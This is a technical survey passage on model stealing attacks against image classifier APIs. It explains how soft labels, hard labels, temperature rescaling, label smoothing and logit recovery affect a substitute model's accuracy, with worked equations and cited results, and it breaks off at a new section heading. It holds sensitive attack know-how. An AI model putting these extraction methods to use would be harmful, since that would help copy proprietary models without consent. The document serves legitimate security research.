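# Refining labels in model stealing attacks: how soft labels and pseudo-labels change the accuracy of a stolen model

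## Model stealing and the labels an API returns

Model stealing, which many papers call model extraction, is an attack on the confidentiality of a machine learning model. The attacker sends inputs to the model through an API, a programming interface that returns the model's prediction for each input. They then train their own model to give the same predictions, without ever seeing the original model's parameters or training data. The deployed model is called the victim, and the copy is called the substitute.

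*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for stealing a model. A thief wants a model that does the victim's job, without paying for the data, the training or the queries. Someone doing reconnaissance wants a local copy to practise on, for instance to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier answer wrongly. Inputs that fool the copy often fool the victim too.

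In the usual threat model, the attacker has little besides access to the API. They know what kind of input it accepts and have many unlabelled inputs, often public photographs unrelated to the victim's task. Queries cost money and may attract attention, so the attacker works within a query budget, the total number of inputs they may send to the victim, including any used to improve labels. Other assumptions about the attacker vary considerably between papers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. When they sorted those 47 by what the attacker knows about the victim's data, outputs and architecture, the largest group of comparable papers contained at most 11.

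### From scores to probabilities, and back to training

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing one raw score per class, the logit, and then applying the softmax function, which turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them sum to 1. For example, a classifier with three classes (cat, dog, truck) might compute the logits 4, 2 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. An API that returns all three probabilities gives the attacker a soft label, while one that returns only "cat" gives a hard label, which becomes the vector (1, 0, 0) in training.

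Training needs a measure of how far the substitute's output is from the label. The common choice is cross-entropy. For a label $y$ and the substitute's probabilities $q$ it is

$$H(y, q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log q_k$$

and training consists of adjusting the substitute's parameters, in many small steps, in whatever direction lowers the average of this quantity. Suppose that the substitute currently gives the photograph 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Against the hard label the loss is −log 0.6, about 0.51. Only the cat probability enters into it, and the loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 1. Against the soft label the loss is about 0.62, and it can fall no lower than 0.44, the value it takes when the substitute's vector equals the victim's. So a hard label pulls the substitute towards certainty, while a soft label pulls it towards the victim's own probabilities, including those of the losing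 classes, which hold information about how the classes resemble one another.

The attack itself is short. The attacker chooses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_B$, queries the victim $f$ on each, and trains the substitute $g_\theta$ on the resulting pairs, which together form the transfer set. In *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), an attack for APIs that return hard labels, the training objective has two versions, which amount to

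$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(f(x_i),\, g_\theta(x_i)\big) \quad \text{for soft labels,}$$

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(\phi(f(x_i)),\, g_\theta(x_i)\big) \quad \text{for hard labels.}$$

The function $\phi$ replaces the largest probability with 1 and all the others with 0. The victim applies it before the API returns the answer, so the attacker never sees the original probabilities.

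These formulas don't use the true class of an input. If the victim labels a fox as a dog, the substitute learns to do the same. Unrelated photographs work as queries because the victim's answers to them still hold some information about its decision boundary, the set of inputs where its answer changes from one class to another. This is true even of a picture of a teapot sent to the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, which has no right answer to give.

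### Five levels of access

Between a bare class name and the full set of logits there are intermediate cases. Jagielski and colleagues list five levels, which for the photograph above would look like this:

| Level of access | What the API returns |
|---|---|
| Label | cat |
| Label and score | cat, 0.867 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | cat, 0.867; dog, 0.117 |
| Scores | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| Logits | 4, 2, 0 |

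How much each step matters depends on the number of classes. With three classes, the top two scores determine the third, since all three sum to 1. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, a label and its score leave the other 999 scores unknown. If the API does not round, the step from scores to logits adds little information, because taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers the logits up to one constant that is the same for every class.

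Published attacks have used both confidence values and hard labels. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values, and they used these to copy simple models outright. In a logistic regression with $d$ input features, each confidence value gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown parameters, so $d+1$ random queries are usually enough to solve for them. Without confidence values, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a neural substitute on synthetic inputs using only hard labels, but their goal was to produce adversarial examples, and they did not try to make the substitute accurate. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff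 Nets*, wanted a substitute that performs the victim's task. They queried large image classifiers with unrelated natural images, mostly assumed access to full probability vectors, and put the cost of a reasonable copy of one image analysis API at as little as $30. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, tried to reduce the number of queries, mainly with hard labels.

Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief have become standard baselines, and *Black-Box Dissector* uses both as its main comparisons. The simplest version of Knockoff Nets queries the API with random images from a public collection and trains on the outputs. A second version uses reinforcement learning to choose which images to send next. In ActiveThief, the attacker gets labels for a small random batch, trains a substitute, runs it on all the images not yet sent, and uses its predictions to pick the next batch. One selection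 rule picks the images on which the substitute is least certain, and another picks those whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of any image already in the transfer set. The attacker retrains the substitute from scratch after each batch. Pal and colleagues spent 10% of the query budget on the first batch and set aside 20% for validation, so a budget of 10,000 queries provides only 8,000 training images.

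### Accuracy and agreement

Two numbers measure how good a substitute is. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly. Agreement is the share on which it gives the same class as the victim, right or wrong. Writing $y_i$ for the true class of test input $i$, $v_i$ for the victim's answer and $s_i$ for the substitute's,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i = y_i], \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i = v_i]$$

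where the bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. Some names in the literature invite confusion. Jagielski and colleagues and Oliynyk and colleagues call agreement "fidelity", and the "extraction accuracy" of Tramèr and colleagues is also agreement, since it compares the copy with the victim and not with the truth.

Ten test images are enough to pull the two apart:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Agreement |
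|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | truck | truck | truck | | |
| Victim | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | truck | cat | dog | 80% | |
| Substitute A | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | truck | truck | truck | 90% | 70% |
| Substitute B | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | truck | cat | dog | 70% | 90% |

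Substitute A is more accurate than the victim, and it loses agreement with the victim because it classifies images 9 and 10 correctly. Substitute B makes the same mistakes as the victim, plus one more. A thief would prefer A, but an attacker who wants to predict where the victim fails would prefer B.

A substitute's accuracy and its agreement with the victim can differ only so much. Two models agree whenever both are right, so agreement is at least the sum of their accuracies minus 100%, and substitute A's agreement equals that minimum. When the victim is accurate, the two numbers are close, so it hardly matters which one a paper reports. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier with 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Ordinary training on 250 of its answers gave 53.35% accuracy and 53.61% agreement, and training on 4,000 gave 86.51% and 87.37%.

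Agreement between a victim model and its copy can stay below 100% even when both are trained on the same inputs in the same way. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the victim's exact training inputs and training procedure on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and the copy agreed with the victim on only 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random starting parameters and the order of the training data raised that to 93.7%. On random noise, agreement was around 60%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from chance in the training process, and better labels may not remove it.

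### What label refining changes

Label refining means replacing or adjusting the labels in the transfer set so that the substitute learns more from them, without changing which inputs are in the set. Most work on model stealing has tried to improve the inputs instead. ActiveThief chooses better queries from a pool of existing data, and *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) does so with an ensemble of models. Other attacks synthesise the inputs. Papernot and colleagues shifted each image a small step in a direction that changes the substitute's output. Pei, Lyu and colleagues, in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing*, train a generator to produce images close to the substitute's decision boundary.

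Results from Pal and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the choice of images and the type of label each matter. With 10,000 queries and hard labels against a CIFAR-10 victim, random selection gave 63.75% agreement, and the best of their selection rules gave 64.20%. When the API returned probabilities instead, agreement rose to 77.29%. On a set of German traffic signs, better selection added 5 points and probabilities added another 14. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, selection added about 4 points and probabilities about 3, but the substitute was already above 95% and had little left to gain. On the harder tasks, at least, the labels mattered more than the choice of images, so an attacker who receives only hard labels has good reason to try to recover some of the agreement that probabilities would have added.

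Label refinements are easiest to sort by the source they draw on. The simplest source is the returned label itself. An attacker with a soft label can rescale it with a temperature $T$, raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total. A temperature above 1 flattens the vector, so the lower-scoring classes weigh more in the loss. At $T = 2$, the photograph's 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Jagielski and colleagues used $T = 1.5$ when training on the victim's scores. Rescaling changes the emphasis among classes but adds no information. It has no effect on a hard label, because raising 0 or 1 to the power $1/T$ leaves it unchanged.

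Further queries reveal more about the victim model. If the API returns only "cat", the attacker can send altered copies of the same photograph to see how much alteration it takes to change the answer, and what it changes to. *Black-Box Dissector* covers part of an image and queries the victim again, in the hope that it will return the runner-up class. It then trains on both the covered image and the original, so it changes the inputs as well as the labels. These extra queries use up the attacker's budget. At ten queries per image, 10,000 queries produce only 1,000 labelled images, and any gain has to be weighed against the other 9,000 images the attacker could have labelled.

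The attacker can also use the substitute's own predictions to adjust the labels, which requires no further queries. If the hard label is (1, 0, 0) and the half-trained substitute gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the attacker can train on the average, (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Label refining, in the narrow sense, means updating the labels from the substitute's predictions during training. It is closely related to self-distillation, in which a model trains on soft labels that it or an earlier version of it produced. The substitute's only information about the victim comes from the answers in the transfer set, but its prediction for one photograph draws on the answers to all the others, so it can add information that the photograph's own hard label lacks. The danger is that the substitute's errors also go into the labels.

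Unlabelled data is the remaining source. Attackers usually hold far more images than they can afford to send to the victim, and even without labels these images show which inputs resemble one another. The attacker can also train on them using pseudo-labels, which are labels that did not come from the victim for that input, such as the substitute's predictions. (Orekondy and colleagues use the term for the victim's own outputs.) Strictly speaking, this goes beyond label refining because it adds inputs to the transfer set. In practice the two overlap, since the same substitute can both correct the labels the attacker paid for and label images that were never sent to the victim.

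## What class probabilities add to a single class name

An attacker who refines hard labels is trying to recover some of the probabilities that the API withheld, so the possible gain depends on how much those probabilities would have improved the substitute's accuracy. The usual argument that they help has three premises: the victim's probabilities reflect which classes resemble one another, they still do so on the images the attacker sends, and the substitute can learn to reproduce them.

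### What the losing classes teach

The argument that class probabilities contain more information than a single class name comes from knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher, to get a model that needs less compute. Model stealing works in much the same way, except that the thief doesn't own the teacher and usually lacks its training data. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the classic explanation of why the teacher's outputs help. Given a photograph of a BMW, a classifier assigns a very small probability to "garbage truck", but still many times more than it assigns to "carrot". These ratios show how the teacher generalises, and a class name alone omits them.

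"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested soft labels on MNIST. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on the true labels made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. The comparison somewhat favors soft labels, because the large network was trained with three safeguards against overfitting, including slight shifts of the images, and the small one had none. Part of the small network's improvement therefore came from safeguards it had not used itself. The 146 errors also came from training on the true labels, whereas an attacker with hard labels trains on the class names the victim returns.

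A second experiment is closer to the thief's situation. Hinton and colleagues trained the small network on a transfer set from which they had removed every 3. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 996 after the researchers raised its bias towards that class. They chose the size of this correction using the test set, which a thief could not do. Everything the small network learned about threes came from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. Training on class names could hardly have produced this result, because the large network would have labelled few if any of the remaining images "3".

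The probabilities are less certain to stay meaningful on the attacker's images. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) trained substitutes on a victim's full probabilities for up to 50,000 images from different sources. The victim classified CIFAR-10 with 95.5% accuracy. Querying it with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, gave a substitute with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave 66.6%, handwritten digits 37.2%, and random noise 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. A second victim, trained to read house numbers (SVHN), was much easier to copy. Random noise gave 84.1%, and images of only five of the ten digits gave 96.1%, close to the victim's own 96.2%. So the probabilities stay meaningful on almost any images when the task is easy, but on a harder task they become less meaningful as the images become less like the victim's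 own data. All these runs used soft labels, so they don't show whether hard labels would have lost more accuracy.

The remaining premise, that the substitute can fit the probabilities, is easier to satisfy. Hinton and colleagues trained a single speech recognition network on the averaged predictions of ten networks, and it kept more than 80% of the improvement in accuracy gained by averaging. An attacker can also make the substitute as large as they like, so they are more likely to run short of labelled images than of capacity.

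### A hard label is rounded, not drawn

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, put the case for soft labels in statistical terms. Suppose that a blurred picture could equally well have come from a cat or a dog, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. An ordinary training set contains one draw from these probabilities, say "cat". A teacher that knew the true probabilities, which they call a Bayes teacher, would supply (0.6, 0.4) instead. Both labels give the correct training loss on average, but the drawn one adds noise. If $\ell$ is the loss on a randomly chosen input $x$ with a drawn label, its variance splits into two parts:

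$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big)}_{\text{differences between inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid x)\big]}_{\text{luck of the draw}}$$

Training on the true class probabilities removes the noise that comes from randomly drawing a single label for each example. The student then minimises a less noisy estimate of its loss on new data, which matters most when there are few examples. In a synthetic test with two overlapping classes, Menon and colleagues found that true probabilities clearly improved accuracy on small training sets, and that the gap narrowed as the sets grew towards 500 examples.

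This argument doesn't carry over directly to an API. A hard label from an API is not a draw. The victim computes (0.6, 0.4), rounds it to (1, 0) and returns "cat" every time. Suppose that the substitute currently gives this picture 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Its loss is then 0.36 if the label is "cat" and 1.20 if it is "dog":

| Label used in training | Loss on this picture | Average loss | Cat probability that training aims for |
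|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label (0.6, 0.4) | always 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Class drawn at random | 0.36 or 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.6, over many draws |
| Hard label from the API | always 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |

The API's classifier returns the same class name every time it is given the same photograph, so its label has no sampling noise for a soft label to remove. The label does have bias, which repeated queries cannot average out. Repeated queries can help when the teacher answers at random, as a language model often does. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows for linear regression that averaging $k$ answers per input reduces the variance of the training targets in proportion to $1/k$.

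A second result of Menon and colleagues covers this case better, because it allows for a teacher whose probabilities $p^t$ differ from the true ones $p^*$. With $N$ training examples, if $\tilde R$ is the average loss computed with the teacher's labels and $R$ is the true expected loss, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Var}\big[p^t(x)\cdot \ell(x)\big] + O\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p^t(x) - p^*(x)\|_2\Big)^2$$

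where $\ell(x)$ now lists the loss for each possible class. More data shrinks the variance term but not the error term. An API that returns hard labels acts as a teacher that is always completely certain. If the true probabilities are (0.99, 0.01), rounding moves the label by a distance of only 0.014, but if they are (0.6, 0.4) it moves it by 0.57. Rounding therefore does most damage where the victim is unsure, and with unrelated photographs that is common. *Black-Box Dissector* gives an example in which a classifier of 200 bird species received an ImageNet photograph. Its top two answers were a hummingbird with probability 0.136 and a yellowthroat with 0.117. The hard label turns the 0.136 into 1 and the 0.117 into 0.

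However, agreement depends only on which class ranks first, and a hard label gives that class more reliably than a random draw, which would have named the wrong class four times in ten for the blurred picture. Since the hard label already gives the victim's decision on the input itself, a soft label can help only by making the substitute behave better on other inputs.

Class probabilities help partly by giving similar training examples similar gradients. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the substitute's logit for class $k$ is $q_k - y_k$, the substitute's probability minus the label's. Suppose two almost identical pictures lie on either side of the cat–dog boundary, and the victim gives them cat and dog probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). If the substitute gives both (0.5, 0.5), the gradients for cat are −0.01 and +0.01 with soft labels, but −0.5 and +0.5 with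 hard labels, fifty times as large. Hinton and colleagues list this lower variance between training cases as a reason why soft targets need less data. Soft labels have this advantage whether the hard label is the victim's most probable class or a class sampled from its probabilities, because the variance comes from differences between inputs.

Even for ordinary distillation, lower variance is not a complete explanation. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) argues that the variance result follows directly from a standard identity and doesn't explain why a less noisy loss should mean fewer classification errors. To explain this, it uses a later result that connects a network's error rate to its cross-entropy with the true class probabilities. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) extends the analysis to the training process and finds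 that teachers whose outputs are closer to the true probabilities give higher accuracy and steadier training.

A more accurate victim is not necessarily a better teacher. On CIFAR-100, Menon and colleagues trained teachers of 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but their probabilities became worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. A very accurate victim that assigns a probability of 0.9999 to nearly every answer returns soft labels that are nearly identical to hard labels.

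### Two queries against ten

A victim with one input and two parameters shows what rounding removes. Suppose that it accepts a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes the probability of "yes" as

$$f(x) = \sigma(4x - 1), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The attacker knows the model has the form $\sigma(ax + b)$ but doesn't know $a$ or $b$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ has an inverse, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so every probability the API returns gives one linear equation in $a$ and $b$. A query at $x = 0$ returns 0.2689, which the inverse maps to −1, so $b = -1$. A query at $x = 1$ returns 0.9526, which the inverse maps to 3, so $a + b = 3$ and $a = 4$. If the API doesn't round, these two queries recover the model exactly.

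Now suppose the API returns only a label, "yes" when $f(x) \ge 0.5$ and "no" otherwise. The answer changes at $x = 0.25$. An attacker who knows that it changes between 0 and 1 can locate the boundary by bisection. They query 0.5 and get "yes", so the boundary is at 0.5 or below. They query 0.25 and get "yes" again, then query 0.125 and get "no". Each query halves the interval, so after ten queries its width is 1/1024. No method can guarantee a narrower interval from ten yes-or-no answers, since they can distinguish only $2^{10} = 1024$ cases.

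An attacker cannot learn the slope from such queries, however many they send. The model $\sigma(40x - 10)$ has the same boundary as the victim and gives the same class name for every input, but at $x = 0.3$ its probability is 0.88 and the victim's is 0.55.

The slope doesn't matter here for accuracy or agreement. An attacker who knows the boundary to within a thousandth has practically everything needed to classify, so the main effect of having only hard labels is eight extra queries. The number of extra queries grows with the number of input features, because the boundary is then a surface rather than a single point, and the attacker has to locate it in many places. This is why the equation-solving attacks of Tramèr and colleagues needed so many more queries without confidence values. An attacker can't solve for a neural network's parameters in this way, but a probability still gives some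 indication of how far the input is from the boundary. A 0.55 suggests that the boundary is close and a 0.99 that it is far away, while the label "yes" is compatible with both.

Modest rounding of the probabilities reduces the attacker's accuracy only slightly. If the API in the example returned 0.27 and 0.95, the attacker would compute a slope of 3.94 and a boundary of 0.2525. The boundary would be off by 0.0025, and an attacker with only hard labels would need about nine queries to guarantee an error that small.

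### Changing the label without another query

An attacker can also alter the returned label by calculation alone. The altered label cannot contain more information about the victim than the API's answer did, but it can still be a better training target, for instance because it changes which errors the loss emphasises or keeps the substitute from overfitting. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) lists this kind of regularisation, along with lower variance, among the theoretical explanations of why distillation works.

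**Temperature.** The usual adjustment to a soft label is to rescale it with a temperature $T$:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/T}}$$

Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and normalising is the same as dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 1.5$, the vector (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) becomes about (0.78, 0.16, 0.06). The order of the classes stays the same, and anyone who knows $T$ can undo the change by raising the new values to the power $T$ and normalising again. But the combined probability of the other two classes rises from 10% to 22%.

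The effect is much larger when the victim is confident. Suppose it is almost certain that a picture shows a 2, and gives 3 a probability of one in a million and 7 one in a billion. At $T = 1$, these two small probabilities barely affect the cross-entropy. At $T = 10$, the probabilities of 2, 3 and 7 become 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. This works only if the API returns enough decimal places. If it rounds to four, both small values become 0 and changing the temperature can't recover them.

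Distillation and model stealing don't always apply the temperature the same way. Hinton and colleagues used the same $T$ for the teacher and the student during training, then set it back to 1. A student that fits perfectly therefore ends up with the teacher's original probabilities. In their ImageNet attack, Jagielski and colleagues rescaled the labels. A substitute trained on such labels at $T = 1$ learns the flattened probabilities and ends up less confident than the victim, which doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants the top class.

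At very high temperatures, matching probabilities turns into matching logits. If $z_k$ is the substitute's logit for class $k$ and $v_k$ the victim's, the gradient at temperature $T$ is $(q_k^{(T)} - p_k^{(T)})/T$. For large $T$, $e^{z_k/T}$ is approximately $1 + z_k/T$. If both sets of logits average zero, this gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\big(q_k^{(T)} - p_k^{(T)}\big) \approx \frac{z_k - v_k}{K T^2}$$

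which is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared difference between the logits. The loss then treats an error on a hopeless class as seriously as an error on the runner-up. Hinton and colleagues point out that this can help or hurt, because very negative logits may hold useful information but may also be mostly noise. In their MNIST experiments, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units per layer. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were best, presumably because a student that small cannot reproduce everything and does better to ignore the least likely classes.

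Raising the temperature can also correct the victim's overconfidence. If a victim assigns a probability of 0.99 to answers that are right only 90% of the time, flattening its probabilities brings them closer to the true ones. By the bound of Menon and colleagues, this should make the victim a better teacher. The improvement depends on the assumption that the victim is overconfident, and flattening would make the probabilities less accurate if they were already well calibrated.

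**Label smoothing.** A temperature has no effect on a hard label, but the attacker can mix the label with the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$y'_k = (1 - \varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With three classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, label smoothing turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). Unlike a true soft label, this vector is the same for every picture that the victim calls a cat, whether the picture resembles a dog or a truck. Smoothing limits the substitute's confidence. With the label (1, 0, 0), the loss keeps falling as the cat logit grows without bound. With the smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the other two by $\log 28 \approx 3.3$, and any further confidence raises it. This can reduce overfitting to a small transfer set. However, smoothing also trains the substitute to treat all the losing classes as equally likely, which is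 generally wrong. *Black-Box Dissector* found that smoothing did worse than self-distillation.

**Missing classes.** An API that returns only its top $k$ scores leaves the attacker to decide what to do about the rest. Suppose that a victim with 1,000 classes returns 0.70, 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. The other 995 classes share the remaining 0.06, and none of them can have more than 0.02. The attacker can set them all to zero and divide the five scores by 0.94, which makes the label a little too confident. They can spread the 0.06 evenly, at about 0.00006 per class, which is label smoothing confined to the classes that the API left out. Or they can treat the 995 classes as one:

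$$L = -\sum_{k \in \text{top } 5} p_k \log q_k \;-\; 0.06 \,\log \sum_{j \notin \text{top } 5} q_j$$

This loss trains the substitute to give the 995 classes a total probability of 0.06 but doesn't specify how to divide it among them, so it uses only what the API returned. Hinton and colleagues used a similar "dustbin" class for models that specialised in a few easily confused categories.

How an attacker fills in the missing probabilities matters more when the victim returns only a label and one score. For the earlier photograph, the true probabilities were 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for truck. An attacker who knows only "cat, 0.867" would split the remainder evenly, giving dog and truck about 0.067 each. This keeps the victim's confidence in "cat", which a hard label doesn't, but loses the information that the photograph looks more like a dog than a truck.

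### From probabilities back to logits

Some training losses compare logits directly, and most APIs return probabilities. Taking logarithms recovers the logits up to a constant, $\log p_k = v_k + C(x)$, and this constant varies from image to image. Truong and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting the mean:

$$v_k^* = \log p_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j$$

The result equals the true logits if the true logits average zero. *MEGEX* (2021), an attack on models that also return explanations, states the assumption in this form. For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 0, the log-probabilities are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, and subtracting their mean gives 2, 0 and −2. The differences between classes are right, but every value is 2 too low because the original logits average 2. The assumption seems to hold very well in trained networks. Truong and colleagues checked three common architectures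 and found mean logits within about 0.00002 of zero. The recovered logits were correspondingly accurate, whereas plain log-probabilities were off by 4 to 5 on average, an error as large as the logits themselves.

The attacker has no images and trains a generator to produce queries on which the victim and substitute disagree. The correction made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where 20 million queries gave a substitute with 88.1% accuracy using recovered logits and 73.2% using plain log-probabilities. The difference was small on house numbers, where 2 million queries gave 95.2% with recovered logits and 94.4% with log-probabilities.

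On CIFAR-10 this subtraction, which uses only the API's own answer, gains 15 points. It helps because the loss, $\sum_k |v_k - s_k|$, where $s_k$ are the substitute's logits, compares the classes one at a time. With plain log-probabilities, the substitute therefore also has to reproduce $C(x)$ for every image, though $C(x)$ has no bearing on which class scores highest. Cross-entropy would ignore the constant, but it isn't a safe alternative in this attack. Training on a closely related loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gave 76.7%, which Truong and colleagues attribute to gradients that fade as the substitute approaches the victim and leave the generator with little to learn from. The choice of target thus affected the queries as well as the labels, so one shouldn't expect the same correction to gain 15 points in an attack that uses a fixed set of photographs.

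Recovery also needs a complete and fairly precise probability vector. A value that the API rounds to 0 has no finite logarithm, and the attacker can't compute the mean from only the top $k$ scores.

### What hard labels cost in practice

*Black-Box Dissector* reports the largest loss, with existing attacks losing up to 30.5 points when the API returned hard labels instead of full probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the substitute's accuracy also fell as the victim returned probabilities for fewer classes. The paper attributes the loss partly to missing information about similar classes and partly to overfitting. Most other comparisons show a loss smaller than 30.5 points.

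Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, compared class probabilities with single class names at equal query budgets. They generated images with Stable Diffusion from prompts that contained the class names, trained the substitute on these images, and then queried the victim on some of them. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, report results against a CIFAR-10 victim for Knockoff Nets, which sends natural photographs as queries, and JBDA-TR, which builds synthetic queries by altering images step by step.

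| Source | Victim's task | Queries | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 generated images | 88.8% | 81.5% | 7.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 150,000 generated images | 72.3% | 60.5% | 11.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 200,000 generated images | 58.5% | 46.0% | 12.5 |
| Wang and Luan | CIFAR-10 | natural photographs | 87.3% | 83.5% | 3.8 |
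| Wang and Luan | CIFAR-10 | altered images | 75.5% | 62.6% | 13.0 |

The last two rows have the same target model, so the accuracy lost by using hard labels depends on the images as well as on the target model. One plausible reason is that altered images often lie near the decision boundary, where rounding changes the label most. In the CIFAR-10 result of Shi and colleagues, the substitute already had 80.6% accuracy before any queries. On the figures in the table, 5,000 hard labels added about one point and 5,000 soft labels about eight. Another passage in the paper gives a conflicting figure of 87% for 5,000 queries without naming the type of label, so the true gap may be narrower.

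Other experiments show that an attacker doesn't need the whole vector. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. They sent it either a tenth of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images or all of them, and trained substitutes on all 1,000 probabilities or only the top five. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the substitute's five most likely, followed by top-5 agreement.

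| Substitute | Share of images sent | ImageNet's own labels | All 1,000 probabilities | Top 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 10% | 81.86 / 82.95 | 82.71 / 84.18 | 82.97 / 84.52 |
| ResNet, 200 layers | 10% | 83.50 / 84.96 | 84.81 / 86.36 | 85.00 / 86.67 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 100% | 92.45 / 93.93 | 93.00 / 94.64 | 93.12 / 94.87 |
| ResNet, 200 layers | 100% | 93.70 / 95.11 | 94.26 / 96.24 | 94.21 / 95.85 |

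Returning only the top five of the 1,000 probabilities lowered the stolen model's accuracy by at most 0.05 points and its agreement with the victim by at most 0.39, and in three of the four rows the shorter answers did slightly better. This contradicts *Black-Box Dissector* less than it seems to. The attacker here sent images of the kind the victim was built to classify, and the true class was among the victim's top five for 97.2% of test images, so those five probably held nearly all of the probability. With unrelated photographs, the victim tends to spread its probability over more classes, so a short list leaves more out. Cutting the answer to five classes looks like weak protection on a task of this kind.

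ImageNet's own labels came with the dataset, not from the victim, so the column that uses them doesn't represent a hard-label attack. The victim's probabilities beat those labels by 0.5 to 1.3 points, which shows that a good victim is a better source of labels than the dataset. This experiment didn't test how much the attacker would have lost if the victim had returned only class names.

In at least one recent test, hard labels produced a more accurate substitute than soft labels. Wang and Luan trained a victim on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images from the MedMNIST collection, and queried it with everyday photographs from Tiny-ImageNet and with a different set of medical images. The paper's text gives the substitute's accuracy as 37.06% with soft labels and 40.15% with hard ones, a difference of 3.1 points, but its table gives 34.69% and 36.32%, a difference of 1.6. Because the text and table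 differ by up to 3.8 points for the same substitute, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs, this is weak evidence that hard labels are better. Results with hard labels are also mixed for StolenLoRA, an attack on image classifiers that developers have adapted with small add-on weights.

Both substitutes in the PathMNIST test were poor, with less than half the victim's 85.72% accuracy. This fits what Truong and colleagues found when they queried a CIFAR-10 victim with handwritten digits. If the victim's probabilities on the attacker's images contain little information about its real task, receiving all of them instead of a single class name gives the attacker little advantage.

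## Estimating probabilities from the distance to the decision boundary

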